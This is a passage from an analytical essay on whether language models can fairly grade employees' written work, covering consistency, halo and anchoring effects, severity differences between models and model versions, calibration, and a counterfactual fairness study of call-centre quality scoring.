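The type of work matters too. *Evaluating creative output with generative artificial intelligence* compared GPT-4's judgments of ideas with those of experts, and found even moderate agreement only when GPT-4 was given a scoring framework and examples from across the range of quality. An employer that pastes in a report and asks for a mark out of ten shouldn't expect the results of a carefully designed study. *Taking It Easy* (Speer et al., 2024), a study of language models scoring the text of performance appraisals, gives guidance on when evidence of this sort can be "transported" to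 a new setting.

Good models can probably judge some kinds of written work about as well as a group of human raters, and perhaps better. The premise about managers is broader, because a manager's rating covers a year of work, most of which produces no document. None of these studies compares a model's rating of that year with the manager's.

### Are models more consistent?

The evidence strongly supports this premise when it means that one model repeats its own scores. In *Is GPT-4 a reliable rater?*, Hackl, Müller and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate the same texts repeatedly over different periods. The intraclass correlations were between 0.94 and 0.99, where 1 means perfect agreement. Li, Zhou and Xu also found their models more consistent than human evaluators. Small changes between runs can still decide a result near the cut-off, as earlier examples showed, but small variations in a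 tired examiner's scoring can do the same.

Different models agree with each other much less. In *Sustainability via LLM Right-sizing* (2025), three models were given identical prompts to score the same workplace documents, such as summaries and presentation outlines, on ten criteria. The intraclass correlation between their scores was below 0.50, which researchers conventionally call poor. AI systems had written all the documents, and employees' work may vary more in quality, which would tend to raise the correlation. Still, the result suggests that an employee's score could depend on which supplier the personnel department chooses.

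Models can also agree with each other more often than with human raters. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) tested models on judging whether texts matched in theme. Each model agreed with human raters 76% to 79% of the time, but two Amazon models, Titan Express and Nova Pro, agreed with each other 87% of the time. Models from the same developer may well share training data and therefore make the same mistakes. A company that checks one model's marks with another could take a shared mistake as evidence that a mark is correct.

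### Does irrelevant information sway models less?

The 2024 preprint reported a halo effect in GPT-4 and compared it to human bias, but the later article by Li, Zhou and Xu found newer models barely susceptible. In the same tests, GPT-4 showed a decline of 35.6%. If that percentage refers to the ratings themselves, GPT-4 would have given about 4.5 out of 10 to work that deserved 7.

The result is encouraging for employers that use recent models, but less so for those whose managers paste reports into whatever chatbot they have, or whose supplier still runs an older model to save money. A model that resists one kind of halo effect may also still be swayed by another. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), for instance, telling a language model that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business model shifted its assessments by 12 to 13 percentage points.

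Halo can also arise within a single piece of work, when a rater's view of one quality influences the marks for the rest. Almog and colleagues noticed something similar while preparing their experiment. When they asked GPT-4o to grade a caption on all three criteria at once, it sometimes gave identical grades and the same justification for several of them, so they switched to a separate prompt for each criterion. An employer can do the same at little cost.

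Some evidence suggests that a language model can judge content separately from style. When Hackl and colleagues gave GPT-4 texts in an unsuitable style, its style ratings fell but its average content ratings stayed the same. Overall, though, its style and content ratings had a correlation of 0.87. This could be a halo effect, in which one rating influences the other, or the better texts could have been better in both respects.

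The same uncertainty affects Hsieh's comparison. The human marks for strategy and planning had a correlation of 0.60, and ChatGPT's only 0.24, which Hsieh takes as a sign that ChatGPT judged the dimensions more independently. But ChatGPT's marks for other pairs of dimensions had correlations of 0.70 and 0.72. Without knowing how closely good strategy and good planning are actually related, one can't tell whether 0.60 is too high or 0.24 too low. Sunkavalli's audit uses a measure of halo meant to exclude the effect of real differences in essay quality. On this measure, 12 models averaged 0.26, about the same as the more halo-prone of two groups of trained human raters.

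Newer models may therefore be less prone than people to some irrelevant influences, but the premise is too broad. An employer would need to test its own model with the information its managers supply.

### From accuracy to fairness

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would require further assumptions about who bears the remaining errors and how employees respond to the new rater.

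Scoring can be consistent and still biased. Suppose a model takes 5 points off every report without subheadings. If the engineering department's template has no subheadings, every engineer loses 5 points for a reason unrelated to the quality of the work. Michael A. Campion, a co-author of the 2016 study, mistakenly treats consistency as proof that there is no bias. Purdue University, where he teaches, quotes him as saying that computer scoring "does not have any bias because it consistently applies criteria across candidates".

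Consistency can make such an error worse for the people it affects. An employee underrated by a harsh manager may get a different manager next year, but if the whole company uses one model, she may get the same unjustified deduction every year and in every department. However, a company can find and correct one error in one model more easily than a hundred different errors by a hundred managers. So whether consistency helps employees depends largely on whether anyone looks for the errors.

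Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee similar pass rates for different groups. According to Campion, a more accurate hiring test often widens the gap in pass rates because it measures any existing difference in skills more precisely. In a later study for the US Air Force, he and his colleagues partly avoided this trade-off. Computer scores for written applications to Officer Training School improved the prediction of selection decisions. They also reduced racial differences, compared with mental ability tests and numerical information such as years of experience. The benefit depended on what the scores were added to or compared with, so it may not appear when a model replaces a manager reading the same reports.

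People may also write differently for a machine. Almog and colleagues paid 208 online workers to describe 20 pictures, with a bonus for each caption in the top 30%. Half expected a graduate student to judge their captions, and half expected ChatGPT. Those writing for ChatGPT wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, against 229) in less time. After adjustment for length, their captions were 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations worse, whether students or GPT-4o graded them. These workers were also about 10 percentage points more likely to use outside tools, which the study inferred mainly from pasted text.

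The effects on quality were modest, and describing pictures for a stranger is very different from writing for one's own employer. But a company that tests a model on last year's reports is using work that employees wrote for human readers. Employees may write differently once they know that a model will score their reports, and the earlier evidence of accuracy may then no longer apply.

### What the text leaves out

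Much of what an appraisal should cover never appears in a document. Suppose two auditors report on different branch offices. One branch had complete records and helpful staff, while the other had lost half its invoices. The report on the first branch is clearer and more thorough, and a model that compares the texts will rightly score it higher. If the employer treats that score as a measure of how well each auditor worked, it penalises the auditor with the harder assignment.

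Teamwork raises a similar problem. The best section of a report may be the work of an uncredited colleague, and an employee who spends a week training a new hire may have nothing to hand in. According to an article from the American Association for Physician Leadership, attempts to make appraisals more objective have tended to rely on metrics and formal deliverables, which often miss contributions such as mentoring, settling conflicts or seeing how to rescue a failing project. The article also notes that managers describe identical performance in very different ways, so their knowledge of these contributions is unreliable.

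Effort is harder still to judge from a text. A polished two-page memo could have taken three days' thought or twenty minutes with a chatbot. Employers may reasonably decide to reward results and ignore effort, but if their appraisal form includes "commitment", a grader can't rate it from the memo.

A promotion examination avoids some of these difficulties. Everyone answers the same question in the same time, and nobody has a more difficult branch to audit. Only the essay is graded, so the model is given nearly everything an examiner would have. The evidence on scoring texts therefore applies better to examinations than to annual appraisals, though it doesn't show whether people who write good essays make good managers.

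For appraisals, the employer can give the model more information. Records of output may help, since Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, found a model more accurate than human raters when both had objective but imprecise data. Information about the difficulty of an assignment or help given to colleagues usually has to come from the employee or the manager. The model can't check whether, for example, a branch had lost its invoices, so its score depends partly on how favourably somebody described the circumstances.

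## Severity and leniency: how the choice of model decides who passes

A model can put essays in the right order and still mark all of them too hard. A company can measure this severity on essays that both the model and its examiners have marked:

severity = average of (examiners' mark − model's mark)

If the examiners give three essays 62, 70 and 81 and the model gives them 55, 61 and 73, the differences are 7, 9 and 8, so the model is on average 8 points more severe than the examiners. A negative average would mean the model is more lenient. The measure is relative, so a model with the right standard will look severe next to examiners who are too generous.

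*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) reports that several studies have also noticed central tendency in language models, meaning that marks bunch in the middle of the scale. The paper examines this tendency in clinical scoring.

A correlation does not measure severity or central tendency, as the earlier example of models A and B showed. A model could therefore have the 0.62 correlation with experts reported in *From Text to Insight* and still mark far below or far above them.

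### How eight points change the pass list

Suppose the company with 200 candidates holds its examination again the next year, and the new candidates are stronger. The examiners' marks follow a bell curve with a mean of 72 and a standard deviation of 10, and the cut-off is still 70. That is 0.2 standard deviations below the mean, so about 58% of the candidates, or 116, pass.

Now suppose a model marks the essays instead and gives each one 8 points less than the examiners would. The mean falls to 64, which puts the cut-off 0.6 standard deviations above it, and only about 27% pass.

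| Model's marks compared with the examiners' | Passes out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 8 points higher | 168 |
| The same | 116 |
| 4 points lower | 84 |
| 8 points lower | 55 |
| 12 points lower | 32 |

The severe model fails 61 people whom the examiners would pass, all with examiners' marks between 70 and 78. The number is large because the cut-off is close to the average mark, where most candidates are. In a selection that normally passes 13%, the same shift in marks would reduce the pass rate to below 3%. Fewer people would miss out on promotion, but they would make up nearly four-fifths of those who should have been promoted.

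### Twelve models, the same essays

Sunkavalli's audit measured how large such differences can be on 2,377 student essays, 977 from the Brazilian practice set and 1,400 in English. Twelve models from four developers each scored the Brazilian essays three times, and eleven of them did the same with the English ones. Employees' reports might produce larger or smaller differences.

On the Brazilian essays, Meta's Llama 3.3 marked 30 points above the human scores on average, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 189 points below them, a difference of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale for the same essays and rubric. Yet the models' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Sonnet's was 0.53 and Llama's was 0.50, so an employer choosing between the two by correlation would have unknowingly picked the most severe of the twelve models.

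All the models except Llama 3.3 gave lower scores than the human markers. This may reflect the human markers as much as the models, because the human scores come from websites that correct practice essays, and nobody has documented who the markers were. The 219-point gap doesn't depend on those markers, because it is a difference between two models.

The English essays allow a better comparison with people, because two trained raters had marked each one. In every set of essays, the two raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the eleven models' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven models are more likely than two people to include an extreme case, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'.

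An employer has to measure a model's severity with the particular rubric and type of work it will grade, because a model that is strict in one setting may not be strict in another. Sonnet 4.6 was the most severe on the Brazilian essays but in the middle of the group on the English ones, where Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most severe. Llama 3.3, the lenient one in Portuguese, marked well below the trained raters in English. Rewording the Portuguese rubric hardly changed the order of the models from strict to lenient, but rewording the English rubric changed it considerably. For some models, asking for one overall mark instead of five separate ones shifted severity by as much as 0.8 standard deviations. The models could give only a score, and they might have marked differently if they had written out their reasons first.

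Repeated scoring doesn't solve the problem. Nine of the twelve models needed only one score per essay to reach a conventional threshold for consistency, and the other three needed two. But on three of the four English sets, even the best model was further from the human marks than the two trained raters were from each other.

Sunkavalli also tested whether correcting for severity would change which models agreed best with people, and found no change larger than chance could produce. The test could detect only fairly large changes, but the result suggests that an employer can choose a model and correct its severity separately.

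Similar differences appear in résumé screening, which is closer to personnel decisions. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three models reached different final judgments on 39% of the résumés, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave higher average scores than its successor, GPT-5.2.

### Strict and lenient examiners

Human examiners also differ in severity, sometimes enough to affect careers. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, studied the clinical examination that doctors take for membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians. They cite a 1974 analysis of one notoriously strict examiner, a "hawk". Of the 367 candidates this examiner had assessed, 46.3% passed, compared with 66.0% of other candidates.

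In McManus and colleagues' data on 10,145 candidates, differences in examiners' severity accounted for about 12% of the variation in marks that the main factors explained. But adjusting the marks for severity would have changed the result for only about 4% of candidates, with 2.6% passing instead of failing and 1.5% failing instead of passing. Each candidate had received 14 marks from ten examiners, so the effects of severe and lenient examiners largely cancelled out.

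When one model grades every candidate, results no longer depend on which grader a candidate happens to get, but no other grader offsets the model's severity. Using several models would only partly help. For the Brazilian essays, the average mark from a panel of the twelve models would still have been 88 points below the human scores.

### Lenient without a standard, accurate with one

Models can also grade too leniently. Rilke and Sliwka ran three studies with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and each study had a clearer standard of performance than the one before.

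In the first test, the model rated how well the chief executives of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had performed in 2024. It used a typical appraisal scale from 1 ("unsatisfactory") to 5 ("outstanding"). The prompt contained only the executive's name and company, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. About 60% of the executives got a 3, "meets expectations", and almost nobody got a 1. Managers tend to rate their own staff in much the same way.

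Those ratings are hard to call wrong, since someone who runs a very large company may well meet expectations. Rilke and Sliwka therefore tried a second scale, on which 5 meant the best fifth of these executives and 1 the worst fifth, so that 20% belonged in each category. The model put 0.2% of them in the lowest category and 3.4% in the second lowest. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned to give few low ratings from its training text, because people tend to write about leaders and employees in positive terms. That explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

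When the model rated five executives in one prompt, its ratings varied more, mostly because it gave more high ones. The share of ratings in the bottom fifth rose only to 0.8%, and the average rating went up.

In the second study, GPT-5-mini wrote short applications for three entry-level jobs, with instructions to make each one match the quality of a particular fifth of applicants. A separate instance then rated them without seeing those instructions. When it rated them one at a time on the ordinary scale, most of the weakest applications got a 2 or a 3 instead of a 1. When it rated five together on the scale of fifths, it put about 20% in each category.

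Rating five applications together also lowered the average rating here, and on the ordinary scale it cut the average error from about 0.75 of a point to 0.51. Rating three together helped much less. The model that rated these applications also wrote them, so real ones may be harder to sort.

In the third study, the work had a measurable result. Online workers had typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, ten to a page, and had got 42.5% right on average. The rater saw a worker's result on one random page and had to estimate the percentage for all ten pages. The model's ratings almost exactly followed a simple formula:

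rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × percentage correct on the page

A worker with 30% correct on the page got a rating of 36, and one with 80% got 62. Both ratings are closer to the average than the page results were. This is close to the statistical optimum, although it looks like central tendency. One page is little evidence, and a very good or very bad page is probably partly luck, so the best estimate lies between the page result and the average. Ratings near the middle are therefore not always a mistake, especially when the rater has seen little of someone's work.

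Human raters who did the same task in an earlier experiment also weighed the page result sensibly on average, but individual raters differed widely. When they knew that their rating would determine the worker's bonus, they rated the worker almost 10 points higher, while the same information did not change the model's ratings. Allowing for how informative the page was, the model's ratings were about 9 points closer to the workers' true results than the human ratings when no bonus was at stake, and about 13 points closer when one was.

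The wording of the scale mattered even with these clear results. On the ordinary five-point scale, the model gave 56.5% of the workers the middle rating, because nobody had defined how many correct images "meets expectations" required. On the scale of fifths, the leniency and the bunching both disappeared, even though the model rated each worker separately.

The third study is the strongest evidence for model raters, but it didn't involve judging writing. A manager who pastes in a report usually can't supply the average and spread of everyone's performance, but an employer can define each level of its scale and provide marked examples. This should make the task more like the third study than the first.

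Rilke and Sliwka also recommend rating employees in batches. But an average employee may get a lower rating in a batch with four excellent colleagues than in one with four poor ones. The company could reduce this risk by rating everyone several times in different random groups.

A rater that gives everyone the same verdict can't help a promotion panel choose between candidates. In *You Are Rejected!* (2025), a simulated hiring evaluation, GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat strongly recommended every candidate, while seven other models recommended every candidate "with reservations". The candidates were themselves language models that gave very similar answers, so they may have deserved similar ratings, but how strongly they were recommended depended entirely on which model rated them.

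### When the provider updates the model

Developers replace their models every few months, and an employer may have little control over the timing. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays, and in every pair the two models differed in severity.

| Older and newer model | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
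| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

The largest shift, 133 points, equals 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores. Measured in standard deviations, that is nearly as large as the 8-point shift that cut the number of passes from 116 to 55. An employer that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two examinations might conclude that its staff had become much worse at writing.

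Sunkavalli had expected such shifts to be "silent", leaving a standard measure of agreement with human scores unchanged, but agreement also changed in four of the five pairs. An employer that keeps checking agreement may therefore notice a change, though it can't tell from agreement alone whether the new model is stricter or more lenient. Employers can't always keep the old model, either. During the study, the provider closed Sonnet 4 to accounts like Sunkavalli's before the model could score the English essays.

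Newer models show even larger shifts. For *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models review papers submitted to an AI conference and score them from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave a 3 or a 4 to 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers. Opus 5.5, released that September, gave those scores to 10% of the same papers. Between two versions of Google's Gemini, the share fell from 68% to 15% on 60 papers. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance in either comparison.

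Telling the models what share to accept did not help. When they were told that the conference accepts about 30% of papers and asked for ratings to match, Opus 4.6 favoured 92% of a smaller sample and Opus 5.5 favoured 12%. Each model reviewed one paper at a time, so it could not count how many it had already accepted.

Part of the change comes from what the newer versions write about a paper before they score it. Guo removed the scores from the reviews and had both versions of Opus rate the criticism. The newer version's criticism alone lowered the share of favourable ratings by 35 percentage points. After the reviews were rewritten in a neutral style, the newer version's listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and the older version's listed 12. Another model checked the weaknesses against the papers and found a similar proportion supported by the text (83% and 87%). So the newer version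 may be harsher partly because it finds more real faults, though that doesn't settle how many faults an acceptable paper can have.

A newer model is not always stricter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how older and newer versions of three freely downloadable models scored research proposals. The newer version of Qwen was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. The newer Gemma was stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones, so no single adjustment could make its scores match the old ones. The newer Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so a manager who read only the comments would not have noticed that the scores no longer distinguished most proposals from one another.

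### When a shift in severity is unfair

If the company promotes the 60 highest-ranked candidates, a uniform shift in scores doesn't change who is promoted, but real shifts are seldom uniform. In Zhang and Yang's comparisons, between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed when the model was changed. For the company, that would mean replacing 22 to 35 of the 60. Some of this turnover would have happened anyway, because a model's scores vary from run to run, but the new version added 12 to 35 percentage points to it. Guo's results are more reassuring. The two versions of Opus ranked 57 papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, and about 12 papers were in the top 17 or so under both versions.

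Ranking also requires enough different scores. In Guo's main sample, the models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while human reviewers used the ends of the scale in 12 of 72. A model that clustered its scores this way on a five-point appraisal scale would leave dozens of employees tied, and the employer would need another rule to decide who got the last posts.

A uniform shift in marks still treats equally good essays equally when the cut-off is fixed. But if the company set the cut-off of 70 by its examiners' standard, the 61 candidates who fail under the severe model have a legitimate complaint, because their essays meet that standard. The unfairness comes from applying a cut-off meant for the examiners' marks to the model's marks. The company could correct this by lowering the cut-off to 62, so that the same 116 people pass as before.

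The company should decide and announce any rise in its standard for promotion. The standard should not rise because a supplier has released a new model, even if the company's examiners had been too generous and the model is right to be strict. Sometimes that will be true, and Guo's findings on the newer Opus lend it some support.

A shift is easiest to call unfair when different versions score candidates who compete with each other. Suppose the provider updates the model after it has marked 100 of the 200 essays, and the new version gives the other 100 essays 8 points less than the old one would have. Two equally good essays now get 72 and 64. Under the fixed cut-off, 58 people from the first group pass and 27 from the second. Ranking doesn't help, because if the company promotes the top 60 from the combined list, about 43 will come from the first group and 17 from the second. The same problem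 arises when two departments use different models, or when someone who narrowly failed last year retakes the examination under a new version.

### Correcting for severity

The simplest correction is calibration. Examiners mark a sample of the essays, and the company calculates the model's average severity on that sample and adds that amount to all the model's marks. Sunkavalli tested this on the Brazilian essays. The models' typical error was 191 points without calibration, 167 with a sample of 10 essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Most of the improvement came from the first 30 essays, but a large error remained.

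The effect on pass–fail decisions was greater. Of all the essays, 56% passed with the human markers but failed with Amazon's Nova Lite when the cut-off was 600. Calibration on 100 essays reduced this share to 10% but raised the share wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. In a group of 200, 20 people would wrongly fail and 32 would wrongly pass after calibration. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve models should make such decisions unaided, even with calibration.

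Calibration corrects a model's average mark but leaves disagreements about individual essays. If the model also bunches its marks towards the middle, an adjustment that suits the average essay still leaves the best essays marked too low and the worst too high. On average, the models gave the fifth of Brazilian essays with the lowest human marks 62 points more than the human markers did, and the fifth with the highest 216 points less. These figures exaggerate the effect, since the essays with the lowest human marks include some that the markers had underrated. In a check on the English essays that avoids this distortion, the models' marks were bunched together in two of the four sets, too spread out in one, and neither in the other.

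A new model version needs its own calibration. An employer can check whether severity has changed by having the old and new versions score the same essays. With 20 essays, this check detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays. The check is cheap, since the more than 110,000 model calls in Sunkavalli's study cost about $460 in total. The employer needs either access to the old version or its saved scores for those essays.

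Correcting the total does not correct the marks on separate criteria, which an appraisal form may also use. The comparison of halo mentioned earlier used different essays and rubrics for models and people. When Sunkavalli compared models and people on the same essays, the typical model showed less halo than either of the two trained raters. That result depends heavily on how halo is calculated, and Sunkavalli regards it as an open question whether models show less halo than people. The remedy is less uncertain. When the models scored each criterion in a separate call, halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell in five of the six models tested.

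## Contextual cues: how information around the work changes its score

An employer may give a model more than the work to be graded. A personnel system might put the writer's grade and last rating at the top of every report, and a manager using a chatbot might paste in a whole email thread. These contextual cues fall into three kinds. Some come from the employee's record, such as past ratings, length of service and job title. Some are other people's opinions, such as a manager's note or feedback on earlier work. The rest describe the setting, such as who the client was, when the work took place or which famous person backed the project.

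### Halo, anchoring and legitimate context

A cue is legitimate context if the rubric gives a reason to consider it. If two employees hand in identical reports and nothing in the rubric justifies different marks, a cue that causes their marks to differ is an irrelevant influence.

Halo and anchoring are both irrelevant influences, but halo carries an impression of one skill over to another, while anchoring pulls scores toward an earlier number. A note calling someone "our best negotiator" might raise her mark for clear writing. A past rating of 60 would pull a report that deserves 72 down and one that deserves 50 up.

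A past rating also carries real information about the employee, which makes pure anchoring hard to isolate. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, avoided this problem by using arbitrary numbers. In one of their tests, the model acts as a marketing manager and chooses what percentage of a budget to spend on a campaign. A second version begins with the question of whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%. The number has no bearing on the right budget, so any shift towards it is anchoring. The researchers tested 20 models, all now old, for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of them.

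Using past ratings is reasonable when the aim is to predict how someone will perform, but it causes double counting when a company adds up several years' ratings. In the experiment by Cantarelli and colleagues, about 35% of the gap between last year's ratings carried over into this year's. If that happened every year, ten undeserved points in the first year would add 3.5 points in the second and about 1.2 in the third, making the three-year total almost 15 points too high.

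### A trainee's report and an old warning

Some cues are legitimate for one purpose and not for another. Suppose a trainee and a senior adviser write equally good reports. If the appraisal form asks how well each did for someone at their level, the model needs their job titles, and the trainee should get the higher mark. In a promotion examination they are competing for the same post, so their titles should make no difference. Even in the appraisal, the title should affect only the standard and not what counts as an error, because a wrong total is just as wrong in a trainee's report. An employer could have the model list the errors before it sees the title, and then apply the standard for that level.

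An earlier warning about the fault being scored is a harder case. Suppose a manager's note records that an employee was warned last quarter for leaving out sources. The model needs the note if it is scoring her improvement. If it is scoring only the quality of this report, the note can draw attention to a real weakness, but it also subjects her report to scrutiny that her colleagues' reports don't get. Suppose two reports each lack four sources, and a rater normally notices two of the gaps but notices all four after reading the warning. At one point per missing source, the employee with the warning scores two points below a colleague whose work is no better. Her score is more accurate, but the comparison is unfair. Checking every report for missing sources would solve the problem without the note.

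### An experiment with 3,000 customer calls

The most detailed evidence comes from call centres, where supervisors traditionally review fewer than 5% of calls against a list of questions. Some companies now use language models to review calls, and the results can affect pay and promotion. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) reports counterfactual tests, which score the same work twice with one irrelevant detail changed. All three researchers work for Observe.AI, which sells call-centre software.

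Researchers gave 18 models 3,000 transcripts of real calls from 12 industries. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had resolved the customer's problem, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They also wrote coaching notes on the agent's strengths and areas for improvement, with a score from 0 to 100 for each.

The researchers varied 13 attributes. Four concerned the agent's identity (gender, ethnicity, religion and disability), and four concerned the agent's manner (directness, politeness, formality and emotional expression). The other five were contextual cues: past scores, role and length of service, type of customer, earlier coaching notes, and incidental details such as the time and the weather.

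To vary identity and manner, the researchers changed the transcript itself by replacing names and pronouns, rewording sentences or inserting phrases. For example, an agent with a disability might mention waiting for a screen reader to catch up. Claude Sonnet 4 checked that each altered version kept the original meaning, and the researchers discarded versions that failed and tried again up to three times. The model rejected 16% of the versions with ethnic phrases and 20% of those with religious ones. Human reviewers then confirmed that about 98% of the accepted versions with such phrases had kept their meaning.

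To test contextual cues, the researchers added a header above the call transcript, such as a line showing that the agent's scores had fallen from 90 to 75 over ten reviews. Because the transcript itself stayed the same, these tests are cleaner than the identity tests, which can change more than one attribute at once. In one example of a gender change, "Michael" becomes "Priya", which also suggests a different ethnicity.

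### Flip rates and score differences

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues used two measures:

flip rate = pairs of versions with different yes-or-no answers ÷ all pairs compared

mean score difference = average of |score for one version − score for the other|

The flip rate counts pairs of versions, so it can understate how many calls a cue affects. Each call had five versions, one for each kind of earlier coaching note, which makes ten pairs. If one note produces a different answer from the other four, four of the ten pairs differ, and if the notes split two against three, six differ. A flip rate of 16.4% therefore means that, for an average model, the answer depended on the note in between 27% and 41% of calls.

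Average flip rates across all the attributes ranged from 5.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 13.0% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. The table gives averages across the 18 models for most of the variations. The last column shows the mean difference in the score for areas for improvement.

| What differed | Flip rate | Difference in improvement score |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier coaching notes | 16.4% | 25.6 |
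| Ethnicity (name and phrases) | 9.7% | 5.5 |
| Type of customer | 9.6% | 7.1 |
| Religion (name and phrases) | 9.2% | 5.4 |
| Past scores | 9.0% | 14.9 |
| Emotional expression | 7.9% | 4.4 |
| Directness | 7.6% | 3.6 |
| Formality | 7.1% | 3.8 |
| Politeness | 6.9% | 4.4 |
| Gender | 6.8% | 3.5 |
| Religion (name only) | 6.3% | 5.1 |
| Ethnicity (name only) | 6.0% | 5.4 |

Earlier coaching notes had by far the largest effect. A plausible reason they mattered more than past scores is that a note such as "needs more empathy" identifies a particular fault to look for, while a falling score does not.

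Some of the large differences in the improvement score are fair. A good coach builds on earlier advice, so coaching notes may reasonably change when the model has a record of what the agent has already heard. A change in the answer to whether the agent resolved the customer's problem is much harder to defend. Some of the flips for manner may also be correct. Under one question, the rater must mark down agents who sound "robotic, scripted, or overly formal", so formality is part of what that question measures.

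Neither measure shows who benefits. A flip from yes to no counts the same as one from no to yes, so a 6.8% flip rate for gender could mean that women do worse, that men do worse, or that neither does. Over a year, flips in both directions largely cancel out across an agent's calls, but if an old critical note sits above every transcript and usually lowers the score, the effect accumulates.

### How many answers would have changed anyway?

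Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also had the models rescore identical transcripts, and the answers changed 3.8% of the time on average. The researchers report these figures next to the flip rates but do not subtract them. The models also scored each altered version only once, so the flip rates include changes due to chance.

Subtracting the rate of change on plain rescoring can reverse a comparison between two models. Claude Sonnet 4 had a flip rate of 5.4%, against 1.3% for plain rescoring, a gap of 4.1 percentage points. DeepSeek's R1 had twice the flip rate, 10.9%, but its answers changed 9.0% of the time on plain rescoring, so the gap was only 1.9 points. Most of R1's flips may therefore be ordinary inconsistency rather than a sign that it is easier to influence. The confidence scores call for the same caution, since they differed by 4.1 points when the agent's gender changed and by 3.4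 points when nothing changed.

Subtraction, though, understates the effect of a cue on an erratic model. Suppose a call has a 50% chance of a "yes" with one coaching note and a 70% chance with another. Two runs with the first note disagree 50% of the time and two runs with the second disagree 42% of the time, for an average of 46%. Two runs with different notes disagree 50% of the time. Subtracting leaves 4 points, although the second note made a "yes" 20 points more likely. The remainder is always the square of the change in probability, here 0.2² = 0.04. An employer can avoid this problem by scoring each version many times and comparing the shares of yeses.

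Claude 3.5 Haiku never changed its answer on plain rescoring but had a flip rate of 10.6% when contextual details changed. The content of those details may not explain every flip, because any change in the prompt, however meaningless, might tip a close decision. Headers about the time, the weather and similar matters offer a rough comparison. They moved the improvement score by 6.9 points on average, almost as much as the type of customer (7.1) or the agent's role and length of service (about 8). So the evidence that models favour senior staff or make allowances for difficult customers is weak, at least on this score. Past scores and coaching notes moved the score two to four times as much as these headers did.

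### Telling the model to be fair

The researchers also added instructions about fairness to the prompts of eight models. The flip rate fell for seven of them, by up to 4.2 percentage points, and rose by 0.3 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average fall was 2.4 points. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues call the improvement modest, and for most of the models it is. But for Claude Sonnet 4, a fall of 2.5 points would remove nearly half of its original flip rate of 5.4%, and some of the remaining flips are due to chance. Adding the instructions takes almost no effort, and they helped more than the reminder that Cantarelli and colleagues gave to human raters, which had no effect on anchoring.

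A model's accuracy is a poor predictor of whether it needs such help. Four of the models agreed with human annotators on 79% to 83% of answers, yet their flip rates ranged from 6.3% to 10.9%.

These results may not carry over to written reports. The transcripts covered conversations averaging 20 minutes, and the speech-recognition software got about one word in nine wrong. A cue can affect the answer more when a passage is garbled than when a report is clear. On the other hand, a request for an overall mark out of 100 gives a model more freedom to take a cue into account than these yes-or-no questions do. The real transcripts are also confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the main experiment. The finding most likely to apply elsewhere is that earlier feedback matters more than names or job titles, because a written appraisal can easily include the same kind of feedback.

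### Famous backers

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* tested a contextual cue in its endorsement experiment and found a shift of 12 to 13 percentage points. A language model compared two descriptions of business models from an investor's viewpoint and chose the one more likely to succeed. The prompt added that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or Saeid Kazemi backed "this model". Kazemi, one of the paper's authors, served as the unknown name. The effects of Thiel's and Musk's names differed by less than a percentage point.

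The paper treats this as a halo effect, but a wealthy, well-connected backer can make a business more likely to succeed. The name would be clearly irrelevant if the model were judging which description was better written. Similarly, the chief executive's support for a project may be relevant to whether it gets funding, but not to whether the employee's report on it is well argued.

The experiment was also very small. It used the same two descriptions throughout, with 20 runs for each name. This is enough to show that the effect was not due to chance for those descriptions, but not to show how large it would be for others. Because every version named a backer, the famous names may have helped, the unknown name may have hurt, or both.

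*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested endorsements attributed to people at four levels of expertise, on tasks in science, law and medicine. It found that how far models departed from their own reasoning often depended on the endorser's apparent rank. If the same holds in appraisal, a director's praise would raise a score more than identical praise from a team leader. Employees who work closely with senior people would then have an advantage unrelated to their written work.

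The role that the prompt gives the rater can affect the result more than a famous name does. In the business-model experiment, changing the rater from an investor to the founder shifted the choice by 16 percentage points, and changing it to an environmental activist shifted it by 69. The larger shift is unsurprising, since an activist might well judge a business differently. But if one manager begins a prompt with "you are a demanding sales director" and another with "you are a supportive mentor", their staff may get different scores for the same work. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends against using language models for performance evaluation, except in an advisory role under strict human oversight.

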